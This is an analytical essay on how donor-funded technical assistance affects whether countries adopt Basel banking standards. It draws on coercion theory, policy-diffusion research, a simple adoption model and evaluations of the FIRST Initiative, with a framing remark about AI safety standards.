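# Technical assistance and the spread of financial standards, with lessons for AI safety standards

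## Financial standards, country assessments and the aid that follows

Financial standards are benchmarks, written by committees of regulators, for how a country should regulate and supervise its banks, securities markets and insurance companies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against them, and donor governments pay for experts to help poorer countries close the gaps that the examiners find. This help, known as technical assistance, consists of expert advice, legal drafting and hands-on work for a government body, and is usually free or below cost. Whether it affects a country's reasons for adopting a standard also matters for AI safety, because a few governments are likely to write standards that many others will have to decide whether to adopt.

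### Who writes the standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors with a secretariat in Basel, Switzerland, writes the international standards for banking. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, of which South Africa is the only one in Africa. The committee admits new members according to how important their banks are to international financial stability, so a small country has little prospect of a seat. It may be able to discuss new proposals at an early stage in a consultative group, which includes the central banks of Angola, Rwanda and Tajikistan, but only the committee's members make decisions, which they do by consensus.

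The other two bodies have broader memberships. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has members from some 130 jurisdictions, though a board of 35 regulators sets its standards for securities markets (IOSCO, 2026). The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), its counterpart for insurance, has members from over 200 jurisdictions (IAIS, *What we do*).

Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. A Basel standard becomes binding only when a country's parliament or regulator writes it into domestic rules. Members have promised to do this on a timetable. The Committee asks other countries to do so too, but they have made no such promise and the Committee cannot force them to make one.

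### The Core Principles and Basel III

The Basel Core Principles, one of two sets of rules that carry the Basel name, are a minimum standard for supervising banks, first issued in 1997. The current version, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), contains 29 principles. The first 13 concern the supervisor, including its legal powers, independence, budget and ability to act against a bank. The other 16 concern what the supervisor should require of banks, from capital to internal audit. The Committee calls the principles "universally applicable" and reports that the vast majority of countries have endorsed them. It also asks for effort in proportion to the size and riskiness of the banks, so a country with a few plain savings banks can comply fairly simply.

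Basel I, II and III are rules about capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Committee designed them for large international banks. Basel I, from 1988, was comparatively simple. Basel II, finished in 2004, was far more complex and let banks calculate their capital needs with their own risk models. Basel III followed the 2008 financial crisis. It raised capital requirements and added rules on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps to meet withdrawals. The Committee expects its members to apply the whole framework, at least to their internationally active banks.

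Many countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted parts of Basel II and III. *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, by researchers at Oxford University, uses a 2015 survey of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries to count how many of 22 components of Basel II and III each had put in place. Nineteen countries had none, 21 had between one and nine, and five had between ten and thirteen. The researchers note that such countries often have too few supervisors for rules this complex, and that credit ratings and credit records are patchy. The IMF and World Bank routinely assess countries against the Core Principles, so evidence about aid after assessments mainly concerns those principles and may not apply to Basel II and III.

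### The assessment programme

The IMF and World Bank began the voluntary Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in May 1999, after the crises of the late 1990s. A team of staff and outside experts visits a country, estimates how its banks would fare under various shocks, and compares its supervision with some of the international standards. Countries joined quickly. *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2003), the two institutions' review of the early years, reports that 45 countries had completed assessments, 25 had assessments under way and 27 more had agreed to take part, together about half the institutions' membership.

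According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*, a web page last updated in July 2026, countries whose financial sectors could spread trouble abroad must now undergo a stability assessment every five or ten years, while participation is voluntary for all others. In the 2025 round, China, India, France and Canada, among others, were required to take part, while Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan had asked to be included. Assessors also find weaknesses in wealthy countries that sit on the Basel Committee. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) reports significant legal gaps that hinder the Swiss supervisor. In poorer countries the World Bank usually works alongside the IMF, and the World Bank's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* reports that the Bank has done 270 assessments in 121 client countries since 1999.

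The assessors leave a confidential memorandum with the government. If the government agrees, the public gets a stability report and sometimes the detailed assessment of a standard, with grades. A shorter document, the Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC), summarises how far a country meets one standard. It omits the grades, on the reasoning that readers cannot properly understand them without the full description. This makes grades harder to study across countries, because the sample includes only governments that were willing to publish them.

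### One country through the cycle

Corvania, an invented country, illustrates the procedure. It has four million people and nine banks, and the families who own most of the banks also own factories and building firms. The central bank supervises the banks, and the country has no seat on the Basel Committee. The finance minister asks for an assessment, and the central bank's staff prepare by assessing themselves. Two outside experts with careers in bank supervision then read the laws, the inspection manuals and, where secrecy rules permit, the files on individual banks. They also interview officials, bankers and auditors.

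The assessments cover Principle 20, on transactions with related parties. These are insiders, meaning major shareholders, directors, senior managers, and their close families and companies. Insiders could lend depositors' money to themselves on easy terms, so the principle requires the supervisor to make banks treat them no better than other customers. Under its detailed criteria, the legal definition of an insider must cover hidden owners and relatives, the bank's board must approve large insider transactions without the directors who stand to gain, and the supervisor must collect figures on insider loans and review them regularly.

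Corvania has a law on insider lending, but its definition of an insider goes no further than the shareholders on the public register. Every quarter, banks send the central bank a list of insider loans, which nobody there checks. The assessors find that one bank has lent a fifth of its capital, at a discount, to a building firm owned by the chairman's son. They can give one of four grades.

| Grade | The Basel Committee's test, in brief | What might earn it in Corvania |
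|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria that apply to it, without significant deficiencies | The law covers hidden owners and relatives, and examiners check the loans and act on breaches |
| Largely compliant | Shortcomings are minor and raise no doubt that the authority can and will fix them in a set time | The law and the checks work, but the reporting form misses some small transactions |
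| Materially non-compliant | Shortcomings are severe despite formal rules, and supervision has clearly not worked, practice is weak, or the authority's ability to comply is in doubt | A law exists, but it has large holes and nobody checks the banks' lists |
| Non-compliant | The country has not put the principle into practice in any substantive way, fails several essential criteria, or has manifestly ineffective supervision | No rule on insider lending exists |

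The assessors settle on "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee acknowledges that it left a wide gap between this grade and "largely compliant" to make assessors state a clear judgment. A bill to widen the definition of an insider is already before Corvania's parliament, but it cannot raise the grade because assessors may count only the rules and practices in force when they visit. The Committee also warns against comparing countries by how many of each grade they receive, because a country with large, complicated banks has to do more than Corvania to earn a "compliant".

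In this case, the assessors then recommend that parliament amend the banking law and that the central bank have its examiners check the banks' lists against company records. Assessors rank their recommendations by priority and name the institution responsible for each. The central bank sees the full draft and may write a reply, but it may not bargain over the findings. The final report records any disagreement.

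Corvania does not have to seek help at this point. In their 2003 review, IMF and World Bank staff described assistance as available "if requested" and reported that many countries had requested it, with high demand in banking supervision. They added in a footnote that assistance often came as part of the assessment itself, so the request was not always a separate step. Some of the aid that followed assessments had purposes other than meeting a standard. Tunisia, for example, received World Bank help with mortgage securitisation and IMF help in planning the removal of its controls on capital flows. Developing countries still need better supervision, and the World Bank urges them to step it up in *Finance and Prosperity 2026* (2026).

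Corvania's central bank might turn to one of the IMF's regional centres or to the FIRST Initiative, a donor fund launched in 2002 to pay for follow-up to assessments. The IMF's *The Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF)* describes another fund, available since late 2017 to poorer and conflict-affected states. The Basel Committee also invites donors to use the Core Principles when they help countries. The same list is therefore used to diagnose problems, choose remedies and later test whether the remedies worked. This is convenient and coherent, but it also means that the standard largely determines what help Corvania asks for.

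The IMF calls technical assistance and training together "capacity development", and Corvania gets both. A foreign lawyer redrafts the amendment. A retired bank examiner visits four times over eighteen months and writes an inspection manual with the central bank's staff, twelve of whom attend a course. The draft, the manual and the course are outputs, the things a project delivers. An outcome is what changes as a result, such as examiners finding the loan to the chairman's son and making the bank deal with it. A project can deliver all its outputs even if parliament shelves the bill and nobody uses the manual. Assessors are supposed to look for outcomes. The Committee tells them that the existence of a law is not enough, and suggests asking how often the supervisor has taken corrective action in recent years.

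Eventually a new team grades Corvania again, though the wait can be long. Azerbaijan's assessment in the 2025 round was its first since 2015. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova* (2026) reports that the authorities had notably improved bank oversight since the previous assessment, in 2014. Moldova also had a banking crisis that year, which gave the government reasons other than the assessment to tighten supervision. Reform can also come before a country's first assessment is published. The IMF's *Republic of Uzbekistan* (2025) records that the central bank adopted guidelines on risk-based supervision in December 2023, well before the IMF published the results of the country's first assessment.

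### Other pressures on the same country

Corvania would feel pressure to adopt the standards even if nobody offered to help. Investors read the published assessments and may want a higher return where supervision looks weak. Rating agencies can consider the quality of supervision when they rate Corvania's banks. Foreign regulators may refuse a licence to a Corvanian bank if they distrust its home supervisor. An IMF or World Bank loan may carry conditions on banking reform, and assessments can inform lending decisions. For example, the IMF's board discussed Brazil's assessment in December 2002 while reviewing a loan to the country.

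Aid is one influence among these, and it tends to arrive in the same years as the others. If Corvania's grade on Principle 20 rises to "largely compliant", the project may deserve the credit, or the minister may have wanted a loan. Comparing countries that received help with countries that did not is only a partial remedy, because governments that ask for help may be the ones that already intended to reform. And some countries reform after an assessment without any donor. Iceland, too rich to need one, responded to its 2001 assessment by hiring more supervisory staff, tightening its rules on bad loans and giving its supervisor stronger powers by law. (Its three largest banks failed in 2008 all the same, so adopting recommendations and having sound banks are also separate matters.)

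Even with a reliable estimate of how aid affects grades, we would know little about why countries adopt the standards. Suppose Corvania's minister requested the assessment in the hope of getting a loan, and without help would have copied a neighbour's banking law to satisfy the lender. The visiting examiner may have given the central bank's staff a rule that they understood, adapted to family-owned banks and wanted to keep after the loan was repaid. Or the project may only have made it easier to do what the lender wanted. Whether the help turned adoption under pressure into adoption by choice depends partly on what "voluntary" can mean for a country in Corvania's position.

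## When is adoption with aid voluntary?

Philosophers have worked out ways to tell free choices from coerced ones when one person makes a proposal to another, and political scientists have studied why policies spread between states. The two groups disagree on whether changing incentives can amount to coercion, and much of the argument about aid depends on the answer.

### Offers, threats and baselines

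The modern philosophical discussion of coercion mostly goes back to a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version of his account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another if it aims to keep the other from doing something and credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive, and the other holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence.

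A price also attaches a consequence to a choice, but nobody thinks a travel agent's customers are victims because they must pay for their holidays. Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, the situation the recipient would have been in without it. Refusing a proposal leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline only if the proposal is a threat. If a donor offers Corvania a foreign lawyer to redraft its banking law, Corvania is no worse off for declining. If a lender makes the same redrafting a condition of a loan, whether this is a threat depends on whether Corvania could already count on the loan.

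Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to be treated. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer, so he classed the proposal as a threat.

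*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of his cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. The new demand is a threat when compared with what the addict expected, which was the dose at the old price. Aid that has become routine may be similar. Suppose a donor has paid to train Corvania's bank examiners for ten years, then makes the eleventh year conditional on adopting Basel III. If the central bank refused, it would lose training it had planned on. But a merchant who raises prices also disappoints customers, and according to a teaching handout, *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt regarded this as a worse offer, not a threat. Whether the donor's condition is a threat probably depends on what the donor had promised and how much the central bank had come to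 rely on the aid.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion is still the usual starting point. Under his two-part test, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave a person worse off than they ought to be, typically because their rights would be violated, and if they have no reasonable choice but to accept. Suppose a foreign regulator refuses a licence to a Corvanian bank because it doubts the bank's home supervisor. Corvania presumably has no right to the licence, so the refusal is not coercive on this test, however much harm it does.

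Some philosophers reject this moral element. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives their example of a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot. The order is legitimate but still seems coercive. Wertheimer himself accepted more than one baseline and let the choice depend on the issue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out. When the issue is why a country adopted a rule, the non-moral reading seems more useful to us, because a justified penalty influences a finance minister as much as an unjustified one.

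A few philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island who is offered work at a bare living wage. If the employer has also been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman considered the offer coercive, because the worker would have had something better without that interference. Donor governments are in a slightly similar position to the employer. Several of them sit on the Basel Committee, and their own regulators decide which foreign banks may open branches, so they offer help with a standard and also attach a penalty to ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Zimmerman that any coercion lies in keeping the worker on the island, and that the wage offer is better described as exploitation. We find this convincing, and it suggests counting the help and the penalty separately even when they come from the same governments.

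An offer that does not coerce may still need defending. The political theorist Ruth Grant (2012), in *Strings Attached*, argues that incentives are a form of power as well as exchange. A donor's offer to write an inspection manual raises few questions as a trade, since both sides gain, but as a use of power it raises questions about what repeated offers do to the character of people and institutions. Corvania's central bank might, for instance, start to choose its projects by what donors will pay for. In each case Grant examines, including loan conditions, she reaches a different and more complicated judgment than the trading view would give. According to *Assistance with Fewer Strings Attached* (2003), the debate on conditional aid had concentrated on whether conditions work and largely assumed that they were morally defensible. Grant's argument gives donors a reason to justify their priorities,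 but it does not show that a country that accepts an offer has acted under pressure.

### Four routes by which policies spread

Political scientists call it diffusion when other countries' earlier choices systematically affect what a government decides. In their introduction to a journal issue on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four routes: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They contrast these with the possibility that each government decided independently. For example, Corvania might tighten its law on insider lending simply because one of its own banks had failed.

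Simmons and colleagues define coercion as a powerful country or organisation changing the opportunities and constraints of a weaker one to get the policy it prefers. The means include force, manipulating economic costs and benefits, and monopolising information or expertise. They note that the IMF and World Bank are often cited as examples, through conditional lending "and other assistance". In a softer form, which needs no deliberate pressure, large countries agree on a rule among themselves and smaller ones find that everyone expects them to join in, as happened with the Basel Accord. Some governments even welcome coercion. The political scientist James Vreeland, whom they cite, argues that governments often take IMF loans because they want someone outside to impose the conditions.

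Under competition, countries copy the standards of the countries they compete with for investment and exports. Corvania would respond much more to the rules of a neighbour with a similar credit rating and exports than to Switzerland's. Aid plays only a small role, helping a country catch up with a rival sooner.

Learning means that new evidence changes what officials believe, either about how to reach a goal or about which goals to pursue. A visiting examiner who shows Corvania's staff how hidden insider loans have brought down banks elsewhere offers such evidence. But people can learn the wrong lesson. In the same journal issue, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied cuts to public employment in wealthy countries and found that governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. A course taught entirely by supporters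 of a standard could have a similar effect.

In emulation, a government adopts a policy because respected countries or experts regard it as proper, whether or not it would work at home. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but in an earlier study Strang and a co-author found that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Aid can make it easier to adopt a policy without putting it into practice, since a consultant can give a central bank a model banking law in weeks even if the bank has nobody to apply it.

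Aid can therefore contribute to all four routes, and Simmons and colleagues concede that the boundaries between them are unclear. The IMF's advice may be coercive when it is attached to a loan, but governments may also follow the same advice without a loan because of the IMF's standing. Their definition of coercion is also too broad for judging aid. Free legal drafting alters costs and benefits, so a strict reader could count it as coercion whenever a powerful donor wants the law passed, even if the country would lose nothing by refusing. We follow Nozick, who would call it an offer, because otherwise aid could never make adoption more voluntary. But Simmons and colleagues' point about expertise still holds under this narrower definition. If every available adviser teaches the same standard, a small central bank may never find out that it had alternatives.

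### Why states break rules

Whether aid can replace pressure depends partly on why countries fail to comply with rules. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, states fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or the change takes time. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally intend to comply. They hold that no statistics could confirm or refute this assumption, and adopt it because it directs attention to practical remedies.

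Capacity is a particular problem when a treaty regulates private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut emissions from factories and cars it needs a law, detailed regulations, technical judgment, staff and money. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required members to report their yearly consumption of certain chemicals, but four years later only about half had fully done so. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries, which mostly could not comply without technical help. The Protocol was also the first treaty whose members committed to giving developing countries significant help with the extra costs of compliance. Capacity is likewise a problem for bank supervision, which also governs what private firms do.

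In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is generally high but argue that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because governments may sign mainly treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that deep treaties need enforcement.

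They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without cooperation. As a treaty cuts tariffs further, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side will punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues also have evidence from actual agreements. Governments that broke the rules of the GATT, the old world trade agreement, mostly did so to protect domestic industries whose support they wanted, and rarely because they lacked the capacity to comply. Downs and colleagues doubt that technical assistance could fix this. They also cite economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol largely required cuts that producers were already prepared to make. If so, its record is weak evidence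 of what aid can do for a demanding rule.

Both articles concern treaties, but a country outside the Basel Committee has made no commitment that it could violate. The tariff model also fits banking poorly because Corvania would benefit from curbing insider loans even if no other country did. The argument about domestic politics applies better to banking. Corvania's bank owners also have factories and building firms to finance, so a better inspection manual will not make them want stricter rules.

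Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation is possible without much enforcement if something changes the underlying incentives. In their view, shifts in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They doubt only that policymakers know how to cause such shifts deliberately. Aid is an attempt to do so, and simple arithmetic shows when it could succeed.

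### A model of the choice

The model below does not come from any of these works. Let B be the benefit of a standard to the country itself and C the cost of adopting it. Let s be the value of the aid that comes with adoption and p the penalty for refusing, such as dearer credit or a lost licence. The country adopts if

B + s + p ≥ C.

It would adopt without pressure only if

B + s ≥ C.

Suppose B is 6 and C is 10. The standard then costs the country 4 more than it is worth, and this gap is roughly what Downs and colleagues call depth. The table shows each result relative to a world with no aid and no penalty, in which the country keeps its existing rules and scores zero.

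| Aid (s) | Penalty (p) | Result of adopting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Refuses |
| 0 | 5 | −4 | −5 | Adopts |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Refuses |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −5 | Adopts |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | 0 | Adopts |
| 5 | 5 | +1 | −5 | Adopts |

With a penalty of 5, the country adopts whether it receives aid of 0, 2 or 5. Aid of 2 reduces its loss, but it would still refuse if the penalty were removed. With aid of 5, or any aid worth at least 4, it would adopt even without the penalty. Someone who saw only that the country adopted could not tell these cases apart, so the number of countries that adopt a standard after receiving help is weak evidence that they chose it freely.

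The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a test in 1975 that matches the table closely. As *Coercive Offers* sets it out, a proposal is a threat if the recipient would be worse off than with no proposal at all, even by complying. This is the case with aid of 2 and a penalty of 5. With aid of 5 and the same penalty, complying leaves the country better off and refusing leaves it worse off, a mixture that philosophers call a "throffer". (*Coercive Offers* disputes Steiner's criteria, partly because an offer can be one that the recipient would rather decline, like aid of 2 with no penalty.)

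A throffer, which combines a threat with an offer, is hard to classify. The aid alone would have been enough to persuade the minister, but the minister may still have acted partly out of fear of the penalty, which could make it coercion on Nozick's account. The arithmetic can show that the penalty was unnecessary, but not that it had no influence on the decision, so evidence about regulators' own motives also matters.

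The dispute over compliance is largely about what C consists of. Suppose 3 of the 10 is the cost of drafting, training and hiring, and the other 7 is the bank owners' resistance. Technical assistance that reduces only the technical share can be worth at most 3, but the country needs 4. If the technical share were 6, assistance could close the gap. Chayes and Chayes mostly have the larger technical share in mind, and Downs and colleagues the smaller. Aid might also teach officials something that raises B. If the visiting examiner persuades them that insider loans are more dangerous than they had thought, B rises, and the country would adopt without aid or penalty once B reached 10.

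So far the penalty has not depended on the aid. But experts must find gaps before they can help close them, and investors, lenders and foreign regulators may hear what they find. Suppose the penalty is only 1 while outsiders know little about Corvania's supervision, and rises to 5 once a diagnosis circulates. With aid of 2 available, adopting brings −2 in either case. Before the diagnosis circulates, refusing brings −1, so Corvania leaves its law alone. Afterwards, refusing brings −5, so Corvania adopts. The exposure changed Corvania's decision, though a statistical study might well attribute the reform to the aid because the aid came first.

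A government that foresaw all this would turn the aid down at the start, because −1 is better than −2. One that did not foresee it could accept the aid and then have good reason to continue, even though it would have done better to decline. Aid of 5 avoids this problem, since adopting then brings +1 whatever the diagnosis reveals. Keeping the findings confidential also helps, although investors may take silence as a sign of bad results. Exposure is not always harmful, since Corvania's depositors might welcome information about what their banks have been doing.

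### Four tests

The evidence on actual aid programmes does not include values for B, C, s and p. We can instead ask four questions that we derived from the model and the arguments above.

1. Did the country ask for the help? A request suggests that somebody in the government valued it. But a country facing a penalty of 5 would also ask for aid of 2, because adopting with help is less painful than adopting without it. It also matters who asked, since a central bank may want a rule that parliament does not, and whether the donor suggested the request. This is the weakest of the four tests.

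2. Could the country refuse and lose only the aid? If so, p is zero and the proposal is an offer. The answer should take in loans, market access and any routine support that the country had come to rely on. It should also cover the moment after the diagnosis, when refusing may cost more than it did before. We give this test the most weight, because it comes closest to measuring pressure directly.

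3. Could the country choose a simpler or different rule and still get help? Imagine a plainer rule with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 6. With aid of 5 it would bring the country +4, against +1 for the full standard. If the donor will pay only for the full standard, the country adopts it without any penalty, and still ends up with its second choice.

4. Did the reform last once aid and pressure ended? If 8 of the cost of 10 fell at the start, upkeep costs 2 and a benefit of 6 is reason enough to continue. If upkeep costs 8, the country will probably let the rule lapse. Survival is only moderately good evidence, because laws also persist through inertia and a good reform can die in a budget cut. It is also hard to observe, since investors and foreign regulators rarely stop paying attention altogether.

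A country can pass some of these tests and fail others. Corvania might ask for help, be free to refuse it and keep the new law for decades, even though the donor would never have paid for a simpler law. Corvania would then have chosen without pressure, but from limited options.

Even a country that passes all four has had no say in what the standard contains. Chayes and Chayes expect states to keep treaties partly because states negotiate them, adjusting the text to their interests and sometimes discovering what those interests are. A country outside the Basel Committee misses most of that process. The foreign lawyer can help Corvania decide how to write Principle 20 into its banking law, but the Committee had settled the principle's content before the lawyer arrived.

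## Programme records: the FIRST Initiative

Britain, Canada, Switzerland, the World Bank and the IMF founded the Financial Sector Reform and Strengthening Initiative (FIRST) in April 2002. It paid for short advisory projects in low- and middle-income countries, many of which followed up an IMF and World Bank assessment. Its records are fairly informative about what donors funded and how well the projects went, but much less informative about why governments wanted them.

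### Why donors set it up

The founders pledged $45 million for FIRST to give out as grants. According to Zwaniecki's (2002) report for the US State Department, *Multinational Group Launches Financial Sector Reform Initiative*, they argued that assessments in over 60 countries (probably including unfinished ones) had already identified what needed fixing, but that many of these countries lacked the money or expertise to act on the advice. Their reasoning resembles Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity.

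The founders also expected the reforms to benefit the countries themselves. They estimated that developing countries had lost about as much in the banking crises of the 1980s and 1990s as they had received in foreign aid since 1950. Clare Short, who ran Britain's aid programme, said that 40 percent of Africa's domestic savings left the continent because nobody could use them effectively there. If these figures are even roughly right, better supervision could be worth a lot to a poor country, whatever foreign investors or regulators think of it.

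The idea for the fund seems to have come from a donor. According to Robert Woodbridge and Subhrendu Chatterji, Britain's development ministry developed FIRST before the IMF and World Bank took it up (SECO 2011). SECO, the Swiss government's economic affairs agency, had commissioned the two outside consultants to evaluate all of its main financial-sector aid, and most of what follows about FIRST up to 2010 comes from their evaluation.

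### From application to finished project

The World Bank held FIRST's money in a trust fund, and a project management unit handled applications. A governing council, which SECO chaired from 2008 to 2010, set the fund's strategy and had to approve the larger projects.

Suppose Corvania's central bank had wanted an inspection manual in those years. It could have applied to FIRST directly, or a World Bank officer who knew about its poor grade on insider lending could have referred it. Either way, the central bank would have had to sign an application. The management unit would then have discussed the design with the World Bank and asked other donors, including some that gave FIRST no money, what they were already doing in Corvania. As a donor, SECO could look at every project before approval, whatever its size.

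After approval, the unit usually handed the project to a World Bank officer, though the IMF ran some projects itself through a separate account within FIRST. The consultants were uneasy about both arrangements because World Bank officers had often let projects slip when they had other priorities, and the IMF reported poorly on its share. The unit could hardly be held responsible for the failure of projects it no longer controlled, and the consultants wondered whether its staff were over-qualified for what had become mainly administration and promotion.

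The arrangement also let World Bank staff assess Corvania's supervision, refer its central bank to FIRST, advise on the project's design and then manage the project. These overlapping roles are not necessarily improper, and people who have already studied a country's banks presumably design better projects for it. But the overlap makes it hard to tell which projects the central bank initiated.

### What the money bought

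The World Bank's summary of FIRST's 2005 annual report, the SECO evaluation and the World Bank's *FIRST Strengthens Financial Sectors* (2015) each give running totals. We calculated the averages in the last column.

| Date | Projects | Countries | Money committed | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 165 | 55 | $29 million | $176,000 |
| June 2010 | 340 | over 80 | $63 million | $185,000 |
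| September 2015 | over 680 | over 120 | over $135 million | about $199,000 |

FIRST had spent $49 million of the $63 million by June 2010. New commitments fell sharply for part of the period from 2007 to 2010, largely because the management unit was badly short of staff.

These were small projects. Assuming an expert costs $1,500 a day including travel, $185,000 buys about 120 days of one person's time. That might cover the lawyer who redrafts Corvania's banking law and the retired examiner who writes the manual. The average country had about four projects in eight years, worth less than $800,000 together. In the earlier model, aid on this scale could cover much of the technical cost of a reform, but it is a weak inducement for a government when bank owners oppose it.

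The consultants also divided the commitments up to June 2010 by theme. (Their percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

| Theme | Share of commitments | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 35% | $22 million |
| Laws and regulation | 26% | $16 million |
| Building supervisors' capacity | 20% | $13 million |
| Developing financial products | 14% | $9 million |
| Other | 6% | $4 million |

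FIRST committed 46 percent of its money to laws, regulation and supervision, the themes closest to international standards. But only about 20 percent of its commitments concerned banking, and similar amounts went to insurance, securities markets and what the consultants call financial architecture. If banking projects had the same mix of themes as the others, FIRST committed less than $6 million to bank regulation and supervision across dozens of countries in eight years. Its record therefore provides fairly limited evidence about the Basel Core Principles in particular.

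Low-income countries received 74 percent of the commitments. Africa was the largest recipient, with about 37 percent of the total. By contrast, 55 percent of SECO's own contribution was for middle-income countries and 45 percent for low-income ones.

FIRST's connection with the assessments loosened over time. In their 2005 review of the assessment programme, IMF and World Bank staff thought follow-up aid could be more systematic, and suggested that governments hold meetings after an assessment and invite FIRST. By 2011, the IMF and World Bank were carrying out fewer assessments in developing countries, and many existing ones were out of date. FIRST increasingly paid for national financial-sector strategies instead, including in Rwanda and Nigeria. The consultants approved of this but thought the link between FIRST's projects and the assessments was poorly defined.

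### How the consultants rated the results

Woodbridge and Chatterji scored each aid programme from 1 to 4. Programmes that scored 3.5 or more had met substantially all of their objectives, those that scored 2.5 to 3.4 had met most of them, and those that scored 1.5 to 2.4 had met only a minority. Programmes that scored below 1.5 had met very few or none.

For FIRST, the reviewers relied heavily on an external evaluation from November 2009, which covered projects up to the end of 2008, and converted its three-point scale to their own. They reviewed 38 FIRST projects, including ten completed after 2008, and interviewed eight FIRST staff in Washington. They took recipients' opinions of FIRST from a survey in the 2009 evaluation, whereas for SECO's projects in Vietnam they met almost 50 people who had benefited.

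| What they rated | Score |
|---|---|
| **Outputs, overall** | **3.6** |
| Advice on laws and regulations | 3.8 |
| Training and other capacity building | 3.6 |
| Strategies and plans | 3.6 |
| Diagnoses | 3.0 |
| **Outcomes, overall** | **2.7** |
| Financial benefit to the recipient | 3.1 |
| New practices taking root | 2.9 |
| Organisational change | 2.8 |
| Greater stability | 2.0 |

FIRST was therefore good at delivering what it had promised, but it is less clear that this changed anything. Advice on laws has the highest score and stability the lowest, and stability is the only item in the table in the unsatisfactory range. Advice on a law can be rated highly even if nobody enforces the law. The consultants counted a project towards stability mainly when it strengthened regulation and supervision, for instance by introducing a method for directing inspectors to the riskiest banks.

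However, the outcome scores probably understate what FIRST achieved. The 2009 evaluators gave low marks partly because they found little evidence of outcomes, and they doubted that such small, short projects could produce any. Woodbridge and Chatterji add that many FIRST projects filled a gap in a larger programme funded by other donors, so their effects would show up only in that programme's results, which nobody had analysed. Most projects never had a measurable target for outcomes. We read the score of 2.7 as a sign of weak evidence at least as much as of weak projects.

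The consultants also thought the 2009 evaluation had been a little harsh, because it gave every project equal weight. They compared two projects at opposite ends of the range. One, on housing finance in India, cost about $500,000, helped raise more than $100 million for low-cost homes and scored 4. The other, on listing rules in South Asia (presumably the conditions for trading a company's shares on an exchange), cost $63,000, had negligible results and scored 1. The simple average of the two scores is 2.5, but weighting them by cost would raise it to about 3.7.

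We are not sure that the weighted figure is the better one here. The $100 million raised for housing is a good result and easy to count, but India did not have to adopt an international standard to achieve it. The benefits of a better rule or a more sceptical inspector are rarely so easy to measure. If we weighted projects by cost or by measured benefit, a few successes in developing financial products could hide poor results in regulation. Two projects chosen for contrast are not enough to show that this happened, but the low score for stability suggests that it might have.

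FIRST scored 3.0 on both remaining criteria, efficiency and sustainability (the chance that results would last). The 2009 evaluators had been more worried about sustainability, especially for projects that trained staff. Woodbridge and Chatterji shared some of this concern. Across the programmes they reviewed, they saw the loss of trained officials to better-paid private jobs as the larger threat to lasting results, and they advised FIRST to check a regulator's pay levels before training its staff.

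The consultants were outsiders, and SECO's evaluation office, which is separate from the staff who run its projects, managed their work. But their client, SECO, was FIRST's second-largest donor and had chaired its council for three years, and they praise its influence on the fund quite warmly. The evaluation is therefore not the view of a disinterested party, though we do not think this seriously distorts the ratings, because the consultants also criticised how FIRST managed its projects.

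### Who asked for the projects?

Under its rules, FIRST was entirely demand-driven, because no project could go ahead without the recipient's signature. The consultants describe its projects as largely demand-driven in practice too, but warn that supply-driven projects could "creep in", because about 40 percent of projects were World Bank referrals and about 11 percent ran through the IMF's account. If these shares do not overlap, roughly half of FIRST's projects came through the World Bank and the IMF, two of its founders, which also carry out the assessments.

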